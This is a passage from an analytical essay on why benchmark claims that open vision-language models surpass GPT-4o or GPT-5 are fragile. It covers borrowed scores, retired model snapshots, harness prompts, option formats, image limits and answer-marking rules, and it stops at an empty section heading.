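The name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which Yu and colleagues and the SAIL-VL2 team used as their comparator, was even less stable. It pointed to the version running in ChatGPT, which OpenAI changed from time to time. The GPT-4o snapshots support structured outputs, which force answers into a format the caller specifies, but OpenAI lists "chatgpt-4o-latest" without that feature. A score for this name describes the model on the day of the test, so readers need that date to interpret it. OpenAI still has a similar name, "chat-latest". On 7 October 2026, OpenAI changed what that name points to and recommended its GPT-6 models for production use instead.

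### Borrowed figures

Many developers compare their own model against a proprietary model's score copied from another paper or a leaderboard, without running the proprietary model themselves.

The six GPT-5 scores that Hu and colleagues share with the Qwen report all match the report's high-effort column: 91.5 on DocVQA, 810 on OCRBench, 79.0 on InfoVQA (questions about infographics), 82.9 on EmbSpatial, 23.8 on RefSpatial and 53.5 on RoboSpatial. The six Gemini 2.5 Pro scores beside them match too. Twelve exact matches can't be a coincidence, so Hu and colleagues must have compared their own run of OpenVLThinkerV2 with Alibaba's runs of GPT-5 and Gemini. They don't mention this in their tables, and they give no snapshot or effort level for GPT-5.

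The comparison with OpenVLThinkerV2 uses GPT-5 at high effort, which beats minimal effort on all six tests, by less than a point on RefSpatial and by about ten on RoboSpatial. OpenVLThinkerV2's narrowest win, 0.2 points on EmbSpatial, would have been 8 points against minimal effort.

By contrast, Hu and colleagues wrote that they reproduced the open base model's scores themselves. This is also in some doubt. *OneThinker* (2025), which presents another 8B model trained from the same base, reports the same base-model scores on all nine benchmarks the two papers share, even though the two teams describe different sampling settings.

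The Qwen Team also borrows some of its figures, which it marks with an asterisk and attributes to "the technical report" without saying whose. The asterisks matter when a table mixes borrowed scores with the team's own. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to do better on MMMU-Pro with its reasoning cut to 128 tokens (71.2) than with its normal reasoning (68.8), but only the 68.8 has an asterisk, so the difference may come from two teams testing in different ways. Hu and colleagues print Gemini's MathVista score of 82.7 without the asterisk it has in the Qwen report, so their readers can't tell that neither team measured it.

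### Where the GPT-4o scores came from

OpenAI published GPT-4o's MathVista score of 63.8 when it launched the model in May 2024. Hu and colleagues printed the same score in the OpenVLThinkerV2 paper almost two years later, in April 2026. *MultiMath* (September 2024), on an open 7B model for mathematics, had already repeated it and credited OpenAI. The figure also appears in *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, and in *OneThinker*.

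Hu and colleagues probably took most of their GPT-4o row from *OneThinker*. They trained on a filtered part of its data, and the two papers agree on all six GPT-4o scores they share, including 70.7 on MMMU. Neither table shows who measured the 70.7 or which GPT-4o snapshot they used. The survey gives 69.1 for the same benchmark.

*R1-Onevision* (2025), a paper on another open 7B reasoning model, reports the same MathVerse score of 41.2 for GPT-4o but a MathVista score of 60.0. Hu and colleagues thus seem to have combined at least two runs of GPT-4o. *R1-Onevision* is unclear about who ran GPT-4o. Its text says the comparison models' scores are published results from VLMEvalKit, a widely used open evaluation harness, while its table caption says the team reproduced them.

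The CharXiv score, 47.1, matches the one in *InternVL3* (2025) for the May 2024 snapshot. That report's other scores for the snapshot differ slightly from those of Hu and colleagues: 83.4 against 84.3 on MMBench, 64.7 against 65.1 on MMStar, and 85.7 against 86.7 on ChartQA. Quite possibly, no single version of GPT-4o produced the whole row.

Three more papers on training open models to reason show how much the scores for "GPT-4o" vary: *Guided Verifier*, *Insight-V++* (2026) and *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025). The table below compares them with the others. Blank cells mean the source has no comparable figure.

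| Source of the GPT-4o score | MathVista | MathVerse | MathVision | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 63.8 | 41.2 | 30.4 | 70.7 |
| *From System 1 to System 2* | 63.8 | | 30.4 | 69.1 |
| *R1-Onevision* | 60.0 | 41.2 | 30.6 | |
| *Insight-V++* | | 40.6 | 31.1 | |
| *Guided Verifier* | | 48.9 | | 67.3 |
| *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* | | 50.8 | | |
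| Yu and colleagues (GPT-4o-latest) | 71.6 | 40.6 | | 72.9 |
| *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (November 2024 snapshot) | 56.1 | | | |

MathVision scores differ by less than a point across sources, so OpenVLThinkerV2 leads by 22 to 23 points on that benchmark with any of them. On MathVerse its lead is still large, at 15 to 25 points depending on the source. On MMMU it ranges from 4.3 points ahead to 1.3 points behind, so the printed lead of 0.9 means very little.

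Snapshots explain only some of this. Benchmarks also have different versions, and the version can go unrecorded when a score is copied. MathVerse includes a "vision-only" version, in which the whole question is inside the picture. In *Guided Verifier*, GPT-4o scores 48.9 overall and 36.9 on the vision-only version. The *InternVL3* report compares models only on the vision-only version, so setting its GPT-4o score beside another model's overall score puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage of perhaps ten points. AI2D can be run with the text labels in its diagrams covered or visible. According to *InternVL3*, the May 2024 snapshot scores 84.6 with them covered and 94.2 with them visible. OpenVLThinkerV2's 87.5 is above the first score and well below the second.

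### What nobody can run again

Rerunning GPT-4o with known settings would settle most of these questions, but that is becoming impossible. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 17 February 2026 as the date OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API, a day later than VentureBeat reported. Nobody can now repeat the tests that Yu and colleagues and the SAIL-VL2 team ran on it. The same page scheduled the May 2024 snapshot for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with this snapshot, so the 63.8 on MathVista can no longer be checked.

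The August and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o remain available until mid-January 2027. OpenAI's notice, dated 14 October 2026, gives three months' warning, although the company's stated minimum for generally available models is six.

Most outsiders won't be able to repeat the Qwen Team's test of reasoning effort after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano shut down on 11 December. *MMVistaReason* (2026), published in October, reports that a 9B open model scores 82.4 on MathVerse and surpasses GPT-5.1. Anyone who wants to check that comparison has until GPT-5.1 shuts down on 1 April 2027.

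Shutdowns also affect scoring. R1-Onevision used GPT-4o mini to extract and score answers on its own benchmark, and GPT-4o mini shuts down on the same day as the last GPT-4o snapshots. If developers published the proprietary model's raw answers along with its score, other researchers could score those answers again years later, even though they couldn't ask the model new questions.

Hu and colleagues can't blame the shutdowns, because all three dated snapshots of GPT-4o and the whole GPT-5 family still worked when their paper came out in April 2026.

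### When borrowing is good enough

Developers who borrow can reply that re-running costs money, and that an official score shows the model at its owner's best settings.

Running GPT-4o on the nine benchmarks in the first table of Hu and colleagues would cost about $140. This assumes about 18,500 questions, each taking 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at OpenAI's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The cost would be somewhat higher if MMBench repeats its questions. Under OpenAI's rate limits, the run would take about 15 hours on the lowest paid tier and about one hour on the next. GPT-5 at high effort would cost more because of its hidden reasoning. Testing ten proprietary models at several settings could be expensive for a small group, but Hu and colleagues compare against only four.

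The case for using official scores is stronger. OpenAI's official MathVista score of 63.8 is higher than the 60.0 in R1-Onevision's comparison and the 56.1 that Microsoft measured, so Hu and colleagues set a harder target by using it. A model's owner has a strong incentive to find good settings, which an outsider may miss. However, the owner's prompts and scoring may differ from those used for the open model. A developer can address this by reporting both the official score and a new run, and explaining any large gap.

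Hu and colleagues used unofficial GPT-5 scores from Alibaba, which sells competing models. This alone isn't a reason to distrust the scores, and they mostly agree with the InternVL3.5 team's, although that comparison included no document or spatial tests.

Borrowing a published score is sound when the source identifies the snapshot, the effort level and the benchmark version, and when the lead is much larger than the differences between published scores for the same model. It is also the only option once a model is no longer available. OpenVLThinkerV2's 23-point lead over GPT-4o on MathVision is easily large enough, though the snapshot is unknown. The 0.2-point lead over GPT-5 on EmbSpatial is too small, and in April 2026 Hu and colleagues could still have run GPT-5 on that benchmark themselves.

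## Prompts, decoding and image handling

Even with a known snapshot and effort level, a developer comparing two models still has to decide what to send them. The evaluation harness determines most of this. It adds an instruction to each question, often with a required answer format, and may add a request for step-by-step reasoning. It sets the order and labels of the answer options. It also sets the temperature (the randomness in picking each word, where 0 means the model always takes the likeliest one), the maximum answer length, the minimum and maximum image size, and the number of frames taken from a video.

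lmms-eval is one of the two common open harnesses, and its developers write that two teams testing the same model on the same benchmark routinely report different results. MMMU provides an example. The Qwen Team reports 58.6 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The documentation of vLLM, a program for running open models, gives 51.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a harness called lm_eval. Both runs used MMMU's validation questions, so the gap of seven points must come mostly from the prompt, the settings, the image handling or the marking.

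### What the harnesses send

The other common harness, *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024), now covers more than 450 model configurations and 330 benchmarks. Each benchmark has a function that builds its prompt. The default multiple-choice prompt contains any hint, the question and the options on separate lines labeled "A.", "B." and so on, and ends with a request to select the correct answer.

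lmms-eval keeps these choices in a configuration file for each benchmark. According to lmms_eval's *Task Configuration*, the default prompts follow those of LLaVA, an early family of open models. LLaVA's prompt for MMMU ends with an instruction to give the option's letter directly. A third harness, EvalScope, tells the model to solve each MMMU problem step by step and put the answer on the last line.

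VLMEvalKit's MMMU prompt lets a model that normally reasons at length do so, the LLaVA prompt instructs it not to, and EvalScope's requires it to. MMMU-Pro's prompt file, *MMMU / mmmu-pro /prompts.yaml*, also leaves this open, with one set of instructions for step-by-step reasoning and another for direct answers. This may be why Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two published MMMU-Pro scores differ.

Both harnesses also allow model-specific prompts. In VLMEvalKit, a model's own prompt function overrides the benchmark's. Its *Quickstart* names Qwen2-VL and InternVL as models with extensive prompt functions that apply only to some benchmarks. lmms-eval lists the variants in the configuration file. For MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, the default prompt ends with a request for a single word or phrase, while the Qwen-VL version ends only with "Answer:".

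Even if a paper evaluated all models with VLMEvalKit, two models may not have received the same prompt. The toolkit's developers write that they did not design it to reproduce the exact scores in benchmark papers, partly because it uses one shared prompt template by default and some models have their own.

Image limits can matter as much as prompt wording. For Qwen's models up to Qwen2.5-VL, VLMEvalKit allows between 1,280 and 16,384 image tokens, while Qwen's own demonstration code allows between 256 and 1,280. A scanned letter-size page stays at full size under VLMEvalKit's limits but shrinks to about half its width and height under Qwen's, not much larger than the version GPT-4o receives. Much of the open model's advantage in resolution thus comes from the harness's settings. VLMEvalKit's developers report that the higher limits help with document reading.

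For video, the example commands in the same guide give the open model Idefics2-8B eight frames per video and GPT-4o one frame per second, which is 120 frames for a two-minute video. The GPT-4o command also puts all the questions about a video into a single request. The commands are only meant to show how to run the program, but anyone who used both and compared the scores would be comparing models tested under different conditions.

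### One question, two marks

Suppose a benchmark contains a circuit diagram with a 12-volt battery and two resistors, of 6 and 3 ohms, connected in parallel. The question is how much current the battery supplies, and the options are A. 1.3 amperes, B. 2 amperes, C. 4 amperes and D. 6 amperes. The correct answer is D, because 2 amperes flow through one resistor and 4 through the other. (The question is invented, but the settings are ones that real harnesses use.)

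In the first run, the harness prompts for only the answer letter and allows 16 output tokens, the limit lmms-eval sets for MME. An 8B model trained to reason starts explaining anyway. The harness cuts it off after it writes that the resistors are in parallel, so the current splits. The output contains no letter, so the question scores 0.

The second run uses the same model, image and question, but with a request for step-by-step reasoning and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The model adds 2 and 4, ends with "ANSWER: D" and scores 1. If GPT-4o answers D in both runs, it beats the small model in the first and ties with it in the second.

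MedVision, a set of tests on medical images, used to stop a model's output at the first blank line, according to its guide, *Running evaluations*. The rule came from lmms-eval, where a blank line separates worked examples. Reasoning models write in paragraphs, so the rule cut some of them off before they reached an answer. MedVision's developers have since removed it.

They also warn against setting the temperature to 0 for "thinking" models, which can then stop mid-reasoning without answering, and recommend 0.8 instead. Yet 0 is very common because it makes runs easier to repeat. *When Should a VLM Look* (2026), a paper on models that can crop an image and look again, uses it for every model. Applying 0 to every model can put reasoning models at a disadvantage, whether they are open or proprietary.

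### Labels and punctuation

The format of the answer options can also change scores, even when the question, image and option order stay the same. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, using seven open models and five benchmarks, including MMBench. They varied the labels (capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals), the punctuation around the label (a colon, a dot, one bracket or two) and the separator between options (a line break, comma or semicolon). This gives 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 formats with the same meaning.

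Random sampling was turned off, and the effect of option order was removed with MMBench's circular evaluation, which repeats each question with the options rotated and counts it as correct only if every answer is right. With four options, this lowers the expected score for random guessing from 25% to about 0.4%.

Scores still varied a great deal. On A-OKVQA, a test of general knowledge about photographs, the 2024 model LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-lowest to first place between two formats, a difference of nearly 50 percentage points. The ranking was more stable on MMBench and on V*Bench, which tests small details in high-resolution images. On both, the same model came first in every format, although the models below it changed places.

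Part of the cause is how a model's tokenizer splits text. It may turn "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the letter A never appears as its own token, although the model must answer with exactly that letter. In formats with this problem, accuracy fell by about 31% for LLaVA-OneVision and 18% for Qwen2-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL and Microsoft's Phi-4 did no worse. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that MMMU and MMMU-Pro use the "(A)" style. The choice of label also matters for other reasons. On V*Bench, lowercase letters averaged 80.1 and Roman numerals 74.3.

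The largest swings occurred in older models, so they don't show that a 2026 comparison is off by 50 points. A follow-up test on V*Bench added larger open models and two from OpenAI, and is more useful for judging such a comparison.

| Model | Lowest of 48 formats | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.7 | 77.4 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 78.9 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 nano | 57.2 | 59.7 | 61.4 |
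| GPT-5.2 mini | 67.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |

Changing only the format shifts the 7B model's score by nine points and each OpenAI model's score by about four. The 7B model beats the larger model in its family in 7 of the 48 formats, so a developer could make either one look better by choosing the format. But the 7B model's worst result is still higher than GPT-5.2 mini's best, so the claim that it surpasses GPT-5.2 mini on V*Bench doesn't depend on the choice of labels and punctuation. The claim might not hold with a longer output limit, since the main study allowed only enough tokens for the option label. If the same limit applied to OpenAI's models, they had no tokens for reasoning.

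Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options and had models answer in their own words, with an LLM judge marking the replies. They compared the resulting model ranking with the multiple-choice ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.67 on V*Bench but only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. At least on some tests, then, the multiple-choice ranking is a poor guide to which model would answer best without options.

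### Marks and text inside the picture

Some benchmarks put part of the question into the image. In BLINK, for example, a model may have to choose which of two points marked in a photograph is closer to the camera, or match a point marked on an object in one picture to a point in another. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) replaced BLINK's usual marker, a small red circle with its label above, with 16 alternatives that differed in color, shape, size or label position. They tested four proprietary and five open models on BLINK and on their own, much larger set of about 35,000 annotated images.

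Changing the marker style shifted a model's accuracy by up to 21% on the same questions. No style was best or worst for all models. On the depth questions, marker size and label position usually mattered more than color and shape, although switching from red to blue markers reversed the ranking of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Feng and colleagues then showed how a developer could exploit this to make InternVL3-8B, an open model, look better or worse. The table gives BLINK depth scores for that model and four of the others.

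| Model | Usual marker | Square marker | Larger label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.5 | 63.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.8 | 75.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.6 | 67.1 | 70.6 |

InternVL3-8B "surpasses GPT-4o" by 4.7 points with the usual marker and trails it by 11.8 with a square one. With a larger label, it surpasses Gemini 2.5 Pro. All these scores are multiples of 1/85, so the test evidently had 85 questions, and the lead over Gemini is a single question. The drop with the square marker is 11 questions, which is harder to dismiss. Qwen3-VL-8B leads GPT-4o under all three styles, so its advantage on this task doesn't depend on the marker.

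Feng and colleagues found that results were more stable on MME, a conventional benchmark, than on BLINK. MME has no markers to vary, so they compared the two in other ways. When they saved the images at four levels of JPEG compression that people can hardly tell apart, the ranking of the nine models changed considerably on BLINK's depth questions, while only one pair changed places on MME. MME scores also varied less across many random sets of 100 questions. Marker effects are therefore a reason to distrust close results on BLINK and similar perception tests, but they are weak evidence about results on MMMU or MathVista.

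Harnesses also differ in whether they send a question as text or as part of the image. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions in both forms, counting only questions whose text the model could transcribe perfectly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o mini scored 84.4 with typed questions and 77.0 with the same questions as images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.6 and 72.9. Putting the questions in images therefore cut the open model's deficit from about 12 points to 4.

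### One developer's choices

Few developers publish their prompts in full. Tencent did so in *Youtu-VL* (2026) for its model of about four billion parameters. The company tested the model with an extended version of VLMEvalKit and chose a prompt for each benchmark.

For MMMU, MathVista, MathVerse, MMBench and RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes), the team added "Think step-by-step" to the prompt. It asked for a single word or phrase on ChartQA, DocVQA and AI2D, and for yes or no on two tests of whether a model describes things that aren't there. This split makes sense because working through a geometry problem in steps usually helps, while answering a DocVQA question in a full sentence can lose marks in scoring that compares strings.

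The team also raised the minimum image size from 64 patches to 1,280 for MMMU, MMBench, DocVQA and RealWorldQA, but kept the default for MathVista and OCRBench. Because the model merges every four patches into one token, a tiny image becomes at least 320 tokens on the first four benchmarks but can become as few as 16 on the other two.

The team's reason for its RealWorldQA prompt is more of a problem. It required reasoning because it had found that reasoning helped "significantly" on this kind of question. If that finding came from RealWorldQA scores, the team chose its prompt using the same test it was reporting. One choice between two prompts can't inflate a score by much, but a developer who tries twenty combinations of prompt and image size and reports the best will gain a few points from luck alone. The model it is compared with gets no such gain if its score comes from one run or from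 another paper.

### The same prompt or each model's best

A fair comparison can mean sending every model the same prompt with the same settings, or giving each model the prompt and settings that suit it best.

Identical prompts are easy to describe and repeat, and they leave the developer little room to favor its own model. They show which model does better under one instruction, which is useful to someone who plans to swap models without rewriting prompts. But no prompt is neutral. lmms-eval's defaults follow LLaVA, and a format that suits one model can greatly lower another's score, as LLaVA-OneVision's 50-point swing shows. Some settings can't be made identical, because OpenAI's servers resize images in their own way. Feng and colleagues recommend treating models whose internals are hidden as a separate comparison group, but almost no tables of open and proprietary models do this.

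Using the best prompt for each model comes closer to measuring what the model can do, which is what most readers take "surpasses" to mean. It also matches how a company would use a model after some days of adjusting the prompt. But the comparison is fair only if the developer searches equally hard for a good prompt for both models, and developers have already spent months learning what suits their own. The search should also use questions outside the benchmark.

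Rosenthal and colleagues picked each model's best option format on one benchmark and used it on the others. This raised very low scores for older models, adding 48 points for LLaVA-OneVision on A-OKVQA. On MMBench, however, no model gained more than three points over the benchmark's standard format, and Qwen2.5-VL gained nothing. For recent models with a sensible default format, a better one probably adds a point or two.

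Many papers test some models with their best prompts and others with default prompts. In *When Should a VLM Look*, each open model runs with its own released prompt and tools, such as image cropping, while the proprietary models get VLMEvalKit's standard prompts and no tools. *Knowing the Answer Isn't Enough* (2025), on reasoning errors in open models, describes a more even procedure that uses each model's default prompt and adapts answer extraction to its output. But the paper takes its baseline scores from VLMEvalKit's public leaderboard, so its researchers didn't control how those models were run.

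That leaderboard suggests how much a shared harness might change the running example. Duan and colleagues list Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74.7 on MMMU, while Hu and colleagues report 81.7. Using the lower figure shrinks OpenVLThinkerV2's deficit from 10.1 points to 3.1. GPT-5's scores are closer together, at 81.8 on the leaderboard and 84.2 in the Qwen Team's high-effort run. Google may have changed Gemini between the two tests, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference in its scores.

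Hu and colleagues' GPT-4o column, apparently a mix of several teams' runs, can't meet either standard. OpenVLThinkerV2 leads by less than a point on ChartQA and MMMU, and changing the option labels or answer instruction can shift scores by more than that. Its MathVision lead is much more reliable, because GPT-4o's score there hardly varies between papers and so probably doesn't depend much on the prompt.

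## How answers are marked

One question in ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in everyday photographs, shows a jet on a runway and asks which airline it belongs to. A model answered "Air France" and scored zero because the reference answer is "Airfrance". Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) use this example in *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* to argue that a score depends on both how often a model is right and how often the marking program accepts its wording. For a claim like "surpasses GPT-4o", this matters most when the marking lowers one model's score more than the other's.

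### The rules

| Rule | Reference | Model's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Airfrance | Air France | 0 |
| ANLS (DocVQA) | Airfrance | Air France | 0.9 |
| Containment (OCRBench) | STOP | The sign says STOP | 1 |
| Relaxed accuracy (ChartQA) | 2008 | 2009 | 1 |
| Option letter | C | A closer look at the graph points to C | 1, or 0 if the script takes the first letter it finds |
| Circular evaluation (MMBench) | Right option in all four orders | Right option in three of the four | 0 |
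| LLM judge | 7 | There are seven sources | 1 |

ANLS stands for average normalized Levenshtein similarity. The program counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the answer into the reference, divides by the length of the longer string, and subtracts the result from 1. If the reference is "Airfrance", the answer "Air France" has ten characters and one extra space, so it scores 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Any similarity below 0.5 counts as 0. The answer "The airline is Air France" needs 16 deletions out of 25 characters, so it scores 0, the same as naming the wrong airline.

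OCRBench's containment rule, which *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives as a formula, is much more lenient toward long answers, because a model that lists several guesses can pass if one of them is correct.

ChartQA's relaxed accuracy counts an answer as correct if |*y* − *ŷ*| / |*y*| ≤ 0.05, where *y* is the reference number and *ŷ* is the model's. The tolerance grows with the reference number. If the reference is the year 2008, any year from 1908 to 2108 passes, but a count below 20 must match exactly. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, therefore requires an exact match for years and uses ANLS for text. *Visual-TableQA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about pictures of tables, assumes that relaxed accuracy inflates scores by at least 5%.

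Researchers also use the 5% rule outside ChartQA. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applies it to numerical questions in CharXiv, which developers usually mark with an LLM judge, so two CharXiv scores can come from different marking rules.

For multiple-choice questions, a script has to find the chosen letter in the model's text. *MultiChartQA* (2024), a benchmark of questions that draw on several charts, specifies the answer format in its prompts and extracts the answer with scripts from MMMU. If a script finds no letter, the evaluation code may mark the answer wrong, pick an option at random or use a language model to identify which option the text describes.

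Circular evaluation lowers the scores of good models as well as guessers. A model that is right 95% of the time in each order of the answer choices, with independent errors, would be right in all four orders only 81% of the time. In practice, errors tend to fall on the same hard questions, so the loss is usually smaller, but circular and plain MMBench scores aren't comparable.

An LLM judge reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, usually without the image, and decides whether the two answers match. It easily matches "seven" with "7", but it can make mistakes.

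### An audit of answers marked wrong

In July 2026, Ye and colleagues measured how many correct answers the string-matching rules reject. They tested four open models (InternVL3-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma3-12B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) and two proprietary ones (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The six benchmarks were ST-VQA, TextVQA (also about text in photographs), DocVQA, InfoVQA and the two halves of ChartQA, one with questions written by people and the other with questions generated by a program. The open models answered all of the more than 41,000 questions, while the proprietary models answered samples of 500 each from ST-VQA and TextVQA and 200 from each of the others.

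Every model was told to answer with a single word or phrase. Ye and colleagues first marked the answers by each benchmark's usual rule. More than 37,000 failed, and these went to an LLM judge, DeepSeek-Chat, which received only text. People then reviewed 570 of its decisions. The reviewers agreed with 97.6% of the judge's decisions to accept an answer, and the judge accepted 95.5% of the answers that the reviewers considered acceptable.

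The table shows how many of the open models' "errors" the judge accepted, and how many percentage points each score gains if those answers count as correct.

| Benchmark | Open models' errors judged acceptable | Gain, open models (average) | Gain, GPT-5.4 | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | 28–48% | 9.2 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| TextVQA | 21–32% | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| DocVQA | 19–46% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
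| InfoVQA | 7–9% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| ChartQA, human-written | 7–14% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| ChartQA, machine-generated | 0–4% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

On ST-VQA, the gains for individual open models ranged from 7.5 to 10.8 points. The judge most often accepted failed answers that listed several items (39%) or read out text (36%), compared with 21% of failed numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. In one case, a model named a medicine "SEPTRA Suspension" where the reference was "SEPTRA".

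Undercounting was about as large for the proprietary models as for the open ones. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the correction raises scores by 3.7 points for the open models, 4.0 for GPT-5.4 and 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The proprietary models gained more on DocVQA and machine-generated ChartQA, but their samples there were small. GPT-5.4 had nine of its 200 DocVQA answers marked wrong, and the judge accepted seven of them. The 95% confidence interval for the resulting gain is 1 to 6 points.

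The order of the four open models changed only on TextVQA and DocVQA, where InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B swapped places. Ye and colleagues still warn against reading much into small gaps, because the average corrections on ST-VQA, TextVQA and DocVQA (9.2, 4.9 and 2.4 points) exceed the smallest gaps between neighboring models (1.4, 0.3 and 0.5). That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a correction that raises two models equally doesn't change the gap between them. Only the difference between their corrections matters, and it reached 3.3 points on ST-VQA, 2.7 on TextVQA and 1.5 on DocVQA, which is still more than the smallest gaps.

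Corrections of this size can overturn a claim that an open model has surpassed a proprietary one. On TextVQA, Llama-3.2-11B scores 84.0 and InternVL3-8B 82.7 under the usual marking, both above GPT-5.4's 82.6. After the audit, GPT-5.4 scores 88.0, ahead of Llama-3.2-11B at 87.4 and InternVL3-8B at 87.5. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still leads GPT-5.4, by 1.4 points instead of 1.7. On ST-VQA, InternVL3-8B keeps most of its lead over GPT-5.4, with the gap shrinking from 7.9 points to 6.0.

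Ye and colleagues audited only answers marked wrong, so their corrections can raise scores but never lower them. A wrong year that passes the 5% rule still counts as correct. Their corrected scores are therefore a better guide to how many correct answers the rules reject than to the models' true accuracy.

They also tried seven harmless rewordings of the prompt on the open models. According to their introduction, these flipped the marks on 6 to 23% of questions. The detailed results range more widely, from 1.8% for InternVL3-8B on machine-generated ChartQA to 29.4% for Gemma3-12B on InfoVQA. All the prompts asked for the same thing, so the flips came from changes in how the models phrased their answers as well as in what they read.

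A simple program fixed some of the undercounting without running any model again. It accepted more forms of each reference answer and removed extra wording, such as "The drinks on ice are", from the model's text. Scores rose by 1.3 points on average, mostly because the program accepted more forms. But it recovered only 17% of the correct answers that the judge had found, so a language model or a person would need to mark the rest.

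### GPT-5's ChartQA score

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives GPT-5 a ChartQA score of 59.7, 27 points below the 86.7 that Hu and colleagues list for GPT-4o. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scores 89.6, and even the 2B version scores 79.1. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 probably doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse at reading charts between 2024 and 2025, because on CharXiv's reasoning questions, which use harder charts, GPT-5 scores 57.8 even at minimal effort, while the 2B model scores 26.8.

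The format of GPT-5's answers could explain this. Suppose a bar reaches 42 on an axis labeled "percent" and the reference answer is 42. If GPT-5 writes "42%" and the marking program converts that to 0.42, or can't read it as a number, the answer scores 0. An answer of "$3.2 million" could fail against a reference of 3.2 in the same way.

Other scores from the Qwen Team fit this hypothesis. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano also score between 48 and 58, whatever their effort setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from 83.3 to 62.6 when its reasoning is limited to 128 tokens, but the same limit lowers its score by only five points on the harder CharXiv questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash does better on ChartQA without reasoning (69.0) than with it (60.6). Chart-reading ability is unlikely to vary in these ways, but answer style easily could. Claude Opus 4.1 scores a normal 86.2, so the problem doesn't affect every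 proprietary model.

A test with more lenient marking gives better evidence. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same prompt, extracted the final answer, and used an LLM to judge whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. Their ChartQA sample evidently had 150 questions, since all the scores are multiples of 1/150.

| Model | ChartQA, Qwen Team | ChartQA, Jiang and colleagues |
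|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5 | 59.7 | |
| GPT-5.4 | | 92.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gains 33 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B gains one. GPT-4o scores 86.0 in this test, almost the same as in Hu and colleagues' table, so the questions can't have been much easier overall. The models with large gains had suspiciously low scores in the Qwen report. *Visual-TableQA* lists a third score for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77.7, about halfway between the other two.

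The 5% rule alone doesn't seem to cause low scores. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 93.5 and 96.5 on the two halves of ChartQA under that rule when told to answer in a single word or phrase. A low score probably requires both strict marking and a prompt that lets the model add units or explanations.

GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, also lost points on ChartQA, in its case because some responses were invalid. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared it with people on the benchmark's human-written questions. Its accuracy was 6 points below people's when only valid responses counted, a gap small enough to be chance, and 26 points below when invalid responses counted too.

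GPT-5 scores 91.5 on DocVQA in the Qwen Team's run. DocVQA's metric, ANLS, gives full sentences almost nothing, so GPT-5 must have been answering briefly there. Long-winded answers are therefore a less likely cause of its low ChartQA score than small additions such as a percent sign. ANLS would still give "42%" a score of 0.67 against "42", but relaxed accuracy could give it zero. Failed requests or a problem with how the images were sent could also have lowered the ChartQA score. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues tested GPT-5 itself.

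Answer format is therefore the best-supported explanation, but it is still a hypothesis. The Qwen Team's raw GPT-5 answers would show whether it is correct, even after GPT-5 shuts down.

The anomaly also affects OpenVLThinkerV2's only win over Gemini 2.5 Pro among the first nine benchmarks, which Hu and colleagues point to. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 94.7 on ChartQA with Jiang and colleagues' marking, instead of 83.3, so the win probably depends on how the answers were marked. The comparison with GPT-4o is more reliable. In the same test, the base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, beats GPT-4o by seven questions out of 150, with the same prompt and marking procedure for both.

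### Learning the expected format

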